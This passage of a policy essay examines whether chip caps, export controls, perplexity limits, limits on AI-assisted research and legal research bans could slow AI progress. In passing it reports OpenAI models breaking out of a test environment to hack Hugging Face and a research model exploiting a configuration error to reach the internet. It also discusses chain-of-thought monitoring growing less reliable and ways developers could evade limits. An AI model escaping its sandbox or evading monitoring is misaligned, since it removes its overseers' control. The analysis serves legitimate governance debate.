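An overhang has happened before, though no pause caused it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. They could easily switch to making AI chips, and huge amounts of text were already in digital form. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This shows how quickly an industry can take up spare resources once it has a use for them. But people bought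 those graphics chips to play games, so the example is weak evidence of how many AI chips companies would buy if they couldn't train with them.

### Chinese developers under export controls

Export controls are the closest thing to a real test of how far good research can make up for a shortage of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has many able engineers. For some time its developers have been only about six months behind their American rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If effective compute at the frontier grows between 15× and 30× a year, a six-month lag corresponds to having about a fifth to a quarter as much.

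The controls never cut off China's supply of chips, so the small lag doesn't show that chips matter little. *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* (Swanson and Tobin, 2025) recounts how Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing the H800, a chip that fell just under the legal limit. The US government took about a year to ban it, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. Later they rented chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that this remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth.

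DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that overcame export controls through research. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls cannot stop a country from building models close to the frontier, though they note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

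However, DeepSeek already had a large stock of chips. It was one of the few Chinese companies that had acquired at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before the controls, and it could have bought its H800s legally in 2022 or 2023. Its chief executive has said that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His interest in looser controls gave him a reason to emphasize chips, though he also had a reason to credit his own researchers. His remark suggests that a company known for efficient methods still wanted more chips.

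Chinese developers credit research for some of their gains. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic says it detected and disrupted unauthorised attempts to train on its own models' outputs, and attributed them to Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. Outsiders can't tell how much each method contributed. To the extent that Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American ones, the six-month lag depends partly on compute that American companies paid for.

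A better test began on 19 November 2026, when a US rule cut off much of Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power overseas. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to rent large amounts of it to Chinese companies, though some operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

Chinese companies expect a limit on compute to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and that the next generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles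 of Nvidia chips, so smaller developers are likely to suffer most.

These are forecasts made within weeks of the change, and some of the delays may have other causes. Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it is unlikely to explain the whole delay, though one of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

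Export controls appear to limit the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing remote computing power would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. American efforts to stop developers from copying the outputs of American models would affect post-training sooner. Firms that build products on existing models have barely noticed the restrictions, according to the founder of one such firm quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. An analyst cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, from the Chinese state-run Global Times, says Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks.

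Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. If Chinese developers fall much further behind in 2027, that would be evidence against the independence part of the claim, although the crackdown on copying, which began at about the same time, could also contribute, and some engineers may leave for places with more chips. If they keep up, the reason could be better research or Huawei's hardware, on which DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5.

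### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons, and published unusually detailed figures on how its researchers used the chips. The first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company did not restart its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)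 reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the shutdown. The restrictions applied to a service that many kinds of run relied on, so researchers could not simply switch to another model.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. During the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

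Research therefore used almost as much compute after the limit on one class of model as before. OpenAI concludes that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A government that capped the largest training runs but not the number of chips should expect the same. The figures cover only one week at one company. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have to find useful alternatives for much longer, but they had little time to prepare for this limit.

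OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, despite the restrictions. That suggests experimental work continued at a high rate, though the figure doesn't show whether the experiments were as large or as valuable as those OpenAI had stopped. The company's supply of compute had also grown a great deal since 2025.

None of this measures the effect on progress, and a two-week pause would hardly show up in any public measure. At 15× to 30× a year, two weeks of growth in effective compute comes to 11–14%. With the scaling exponent used earlier, losing that growth would raise a model's log-perplexity by only about half a percent, from 0.760 to 0.764 or 0.765.

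The pause has ended, but OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. Chips used for monitoring are not available for research, so a safety requirement can mildly limit research compute even when no rule restricts chips.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Stopping internal inference matters more now that AI does some of the research, because researchers lose the use of their most capable models as well as their training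 runs. But the halt was not complete, because OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed.

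## What a limit on research would require

A cap on chips slows research that needs chips, but researchers can keep finding better methods on the hardware they have left. Governments that want a slowdown to last therefore have to limit research as well, or keep lowering the cap.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks chips and research are hard to separate. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that growing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence, and he sees new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling". He adds that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, a chip cap would by itself slow most of the research that matters. But the two may also go together because the companies with the most chips can hire the best researchers.

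In that essay, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki called for a slowdown. He believes no developer has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

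### Limits on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit based on log-perplexity "and other measurements", and not go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on another limit and another milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

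This milestone bears directly on the limit because falling log-perplexity weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, the main method OpenAI uses to watch its models. In the September essay, Pachocki explains that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

This limit is attractive for a slowdown because it applies to the result, whether a developer reaches a score of 0.70 with more chips, better data or a new algorithm. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who doubted that log-perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone because greater compute efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called log-perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

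The limit might take effect soon. With the scaling exponent used earlier, going from OpenAI's 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new capabilities, takes about five to nine times as much effective compute:

$$\left(\frac{0.76}{0.70}\right)^{20} \approx 5.2, \qquad \left(\frac{0.76}{0.68}\right)^{20} \approx 9.2$$

If effective compute grows between 15× and 30× a year, that is six to ten months of progress.

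Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the metric himself:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

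A limit is hard to choose because regulators don't know the floor, so they could not tell how large an improvement they were permitting. A model that went from 0.70 to 0.69 would lose a tenth of its remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fortieth if the floor were 0.30.

The neglect of post-training is probably a bigger problem. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have released almost everything it did release until late 2025, including its reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. The "other measurements" would have to cover such gains, but Pachocki does not say what those measurements are. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out an older scheme that relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development, and other developers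 learn of the danger. The tests would catch gains from post-training, but only in the capabilities somebody had thought to test. Pachocki wants a general measure because new capabilities have appeared without warning.

It is also unclear who would check compliance. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says Reuters found that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Sam Altman hopes to develop the idea through the White House accords, in which the leading developers agreed to set safety standards. Microsoft has supported the proposal and published a score for its own model. It could do this because OpenAI let it use the same test set and the two companies use the same tokeniser, which Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called a special case. Even in this case,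 the score was self-reported. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its scores too.

A limit would also give developers a new reason to cheat, because they would want a high score instead of the low one they want now. A developer could submit an early version of its model, or leave code resembling the test set out of its training data. It could also switch to a tokeniser whose tokens cover more text. A 5% rise in loss per token would be enough to hide a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute. Measuring loss per byte would stop the tokeniser trick. Stopping the others would require an independent evaluator to run the finished base model on text the developer had never seen. Benchmark results far better than the model's score suggested would be grounds for suspicion, though good post-training could also produce them.

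Even a well-enforced limit of this kind would not slow the search for better methods. If efficiency tripled every year, training a model at the limit would take 1/27 as much compute after three years, and many more developers could afford to cross it.

### Limits on AI that does AI research

Some proposals focus on the use of AI to speed up research. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison. They include Pachocki, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder.

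The letter's signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads their request as preparation for coordinating later. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that no company or country can slow things down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world currently lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier. This admission is notable because the signatories would have to work under those tools, but the letter doesn't include a design for them.

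Amodei's essay of September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has more detail. Amodei wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up, and he expects progress to feel fast even so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes three steps:

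1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
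3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. In his November follow-up, Amodei recommended speed limits to prevent fully self-sustaining AI research, among other principles for legislation. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means his five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of other rules. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and thinks its race to build superintelligence pushes others to race too.

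Companies already collect some of the figures needed for a limit on automated research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. By mid-August, its median researcher spent more than $600 a day on AI inference, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each spent more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI thinks publishing such measurements should eventually be mandatory.

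A limit that banned only fully automated research would allow all of this, because people still direct the work. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. Anthropic doubled its pace, by METR's estimate, while AI was mostly assisting people. To slow that kind of progress, a rule would have to limit assistance too. In the illustrative split given earlier, AI's help supplied 0.8 of Anthropic's 2.0 units of progress, so banning all AI help would cut the pace by 40%. The actual effect could be smaller, since people would do some of the work instead, or larger as AI becomes more useful.

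Evaluators inside a company could track how much inference its researchers use, how many experiments agents start, and how often people intervene. A developer could get around a limit by having staff approve agents' plans without reading them, or by recording research as product work. Evaluators could use the company's logs to detect the first from approvals that took only seconds, and the second from a product team whose agents kept launching training runs. People outside the company probably could not see this evidence.

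Checking from outside whether a developer is obeying the limit is hard because running a model for research looks much like running it for customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore prevent training by slowing the connections, but this would not stop a model from doing research. Scher and colleagues considered this a lesser problem because, as of August 2025, models did not seem able to advance the field substantially. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true.

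A ban on AI assistance would also slow safety research. The advances in alignment and monitoring that Pachocki cites came out of general AI progress, and OpenAI wants to use an automated researcher to work on alignment. Regulators could exempt safety work, but then they would have to decide which experiments qualified.

### Keeping methods secret

Developers already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Secrecy slows those who would copy a method, but the developer that found it can use it immediately. Secrecy therefore contributes to a slowdown only if the leaders are also limiting themselves in some other way, and otherwise it mainly lengthens their lead.

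The history of reasoning models gives a rough idea of how long secrecy delays competitors. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, whose details were secret, while others reproduced the basic effect of DeepSeek's published method within days. The difference is real, but four months is short, and DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared.

Some knowledge is harder to copy because nobody writes it down. Training a very large model takes judgement about which small-scale results to trust and what to do when a run goes wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to build a leading model. But DeepSeek listed only 199 authors on its V3 paper. If a team of that size can catch up in months, unwritten know-how is a bigger barrier to newcomers than to capable rivals.

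Companies are mostly responsible for protecting their own secrets. Ideas can leak when an employee changes jobs or a rival trains on a model's outputs. OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought from users partly to prevent such training, though Pachocki says the main reason was to keep them useful for monitoring. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised copying. A leak might cause a sudden fall in the compute a rival needs to reach a given level of performance, but an independent discovery could have the same effect.

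Secrecy also makes other limits harder to verify, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Evaluators need to see methods to judge them, but each evaluator who sees them could leak them. Publishing scores without methods, as OpenAI did, avoids part of this conflict.

### Banning some research by law

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members of MIRI's governance team, would go much further than the companies' proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely,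 which could take decades.

The drafters call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them for three reasons. Steady improvement in methods would let ever smaller clusters train dangerous models. Sudden advances could do the same with little warning. The transformer, on the estimate they use, provided about two years' worth of progress at once. And an approach other than deep learning might need very little compute.

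The drafters' own figures show how quickly the first problem would grow. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The table shows how long the same chips would take to match two larger runs made with today's methods if efficiency kept improving 3× a year.

| Years of unrestricted research | Time to match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
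|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 3 | 27 days | 7.4 years |
| 5 | 3 days | 10 months |

After five years, a cluster too small to monitor could produce a model as good as one from a very large training run today. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, as Forethought estimates it would have at a fixed, small amount of compute, this would take about eight years, and the case for banning research would be much weaker.

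Article VIII of the draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. A new international body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

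Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

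A country under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's executive council. But the council decides by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft also allows each country to investigate the other with its own intelligence services, which would matter more than inspections if relations were bad.

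Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case in 1979. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The United States also treated encryption as a military technology until 1996, so a government can restrict a kind of mathematics for years, though it may eventually give up. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict than AI in one respect, because a physicist with a secret design still needs uranium or plutonium.

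### Whether research can be stopped

Many people doubt that a limit on research could work, because ideas take few resources to develop, spread fast and can be developed in secret. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse, but it would do little to slow progress if the developer kept using the model for its own research.

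The evidence that research ideas take little compute is mixed. Barnett's list suggests that many take little to find, but proving them at full scale takes far more. Ideas spread fast once somebody publishes them. A ban on publication would slow this, though probably not by much among the few companies that hire from one another.

A large project is harder to keep secret than a small one. Scher and colleagues estimate how many people a government would need to watch.

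| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a guess. Six major model announcements and papers list 2,708 contributors between them, and the drafters nearly doubled that to allow for companies that publish no such lists. If progress depends on the first two groups, a determined government could keep track of most of the people in them. They work for a small number of companies, most would obey the law, and if a secret project hired hundreds of them, any one could expose it.

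The drafters concede that smaller efforts are harder to find. An alternative to deep learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which is the kind of discovery Byrnes expects. Whoever discovers it may not belong to any group that the authorities are watching. A legal ban on research is therefore weakest where progress depends least on compute. Governments can find research that needs large numbers of chips, but limits on chips would already slow much of it. Those limits would not stop research that needs only a whiteboard and one gaming chip, and surveillance would very likely fail to detect it.

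A ban would add the most by covering research between those extremes. Work that takes a dozen people and a few hundred chips could advance under a cap on large training runs, but is big enough for inspectors or whistleblowers to notice.

A ban could also be useful without stopping all research. Suppose it halved the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Methods that had improved 3× a year would then improve about 1.7× a year, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. But progress sometimes comes in large steps, so one undetected discovery could undo years of delay. People who say research cannot be stopped are probably right about an isolated researcher with an unusual idea, but less likely to be right about the organised work that has produced most recent gains.

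### What open science would lose

The restrictions would affect people who do not intend to build superintelligence. Under the draft agreement, professors could not teach prohibited methods and students could not publish them. Governments would interview people and track their jobs without suspecting them of anything. The drafters accept that these powers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that letting a few people control superintelligence would be worse.

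The boundary would be hard to draw. The researchers who introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, the kind of specific application the draft is meant to protect. A regulator would have had to either allow the most important advance of the period or block a useful paper about translation. Inspectors would face the same problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

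If researchers published less, outsiders would also have less evidence about AI progress. Barnett's estimates and the MIT experiments both relied on published methods. With less evidence of how fast methods were improving, governments would find it harder to judge when to lower a compute cap.

Limits on measured capability avoid most of these drawbacks because people could still study and publish. They also allow methods to keep improving. Limits on AI assistance fall in between, since they would restrict how the largest companies work but not what a university could publish.

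### Developers and countries that refuse

Each developer has a reason to let others slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each may gain by racing even though all would be safer if they slowed together. Pachocki similarly writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice.

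Shared limits would also need Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to agree to the same measurements. A government could compel the developers under its jurisdiction. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. This shows how quickly a government can stop companies from offering a finished model. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop research, because officials would first have to find it.

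Other countries are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the current US frontier in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple of years. Secrecy and limits on chip exports could lengthen both periods.

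The draft agreement relies on rewards as well as pressure. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries normally could not buy them. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities. The threat of force risks war, especially since intelligence about a research programme could be wrong.

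These measures work best against a country that needs many imported chips. Members could refuse to sell it chips, watch its data centres and, in the extreme case, destroy them. A country that had found a way to make AGI with ordinary computers would need nothing the coalition controls. The drafters acknowledge that the measures depend on AI development continuing to need substantial computing resources, and warn that this may already be changing.
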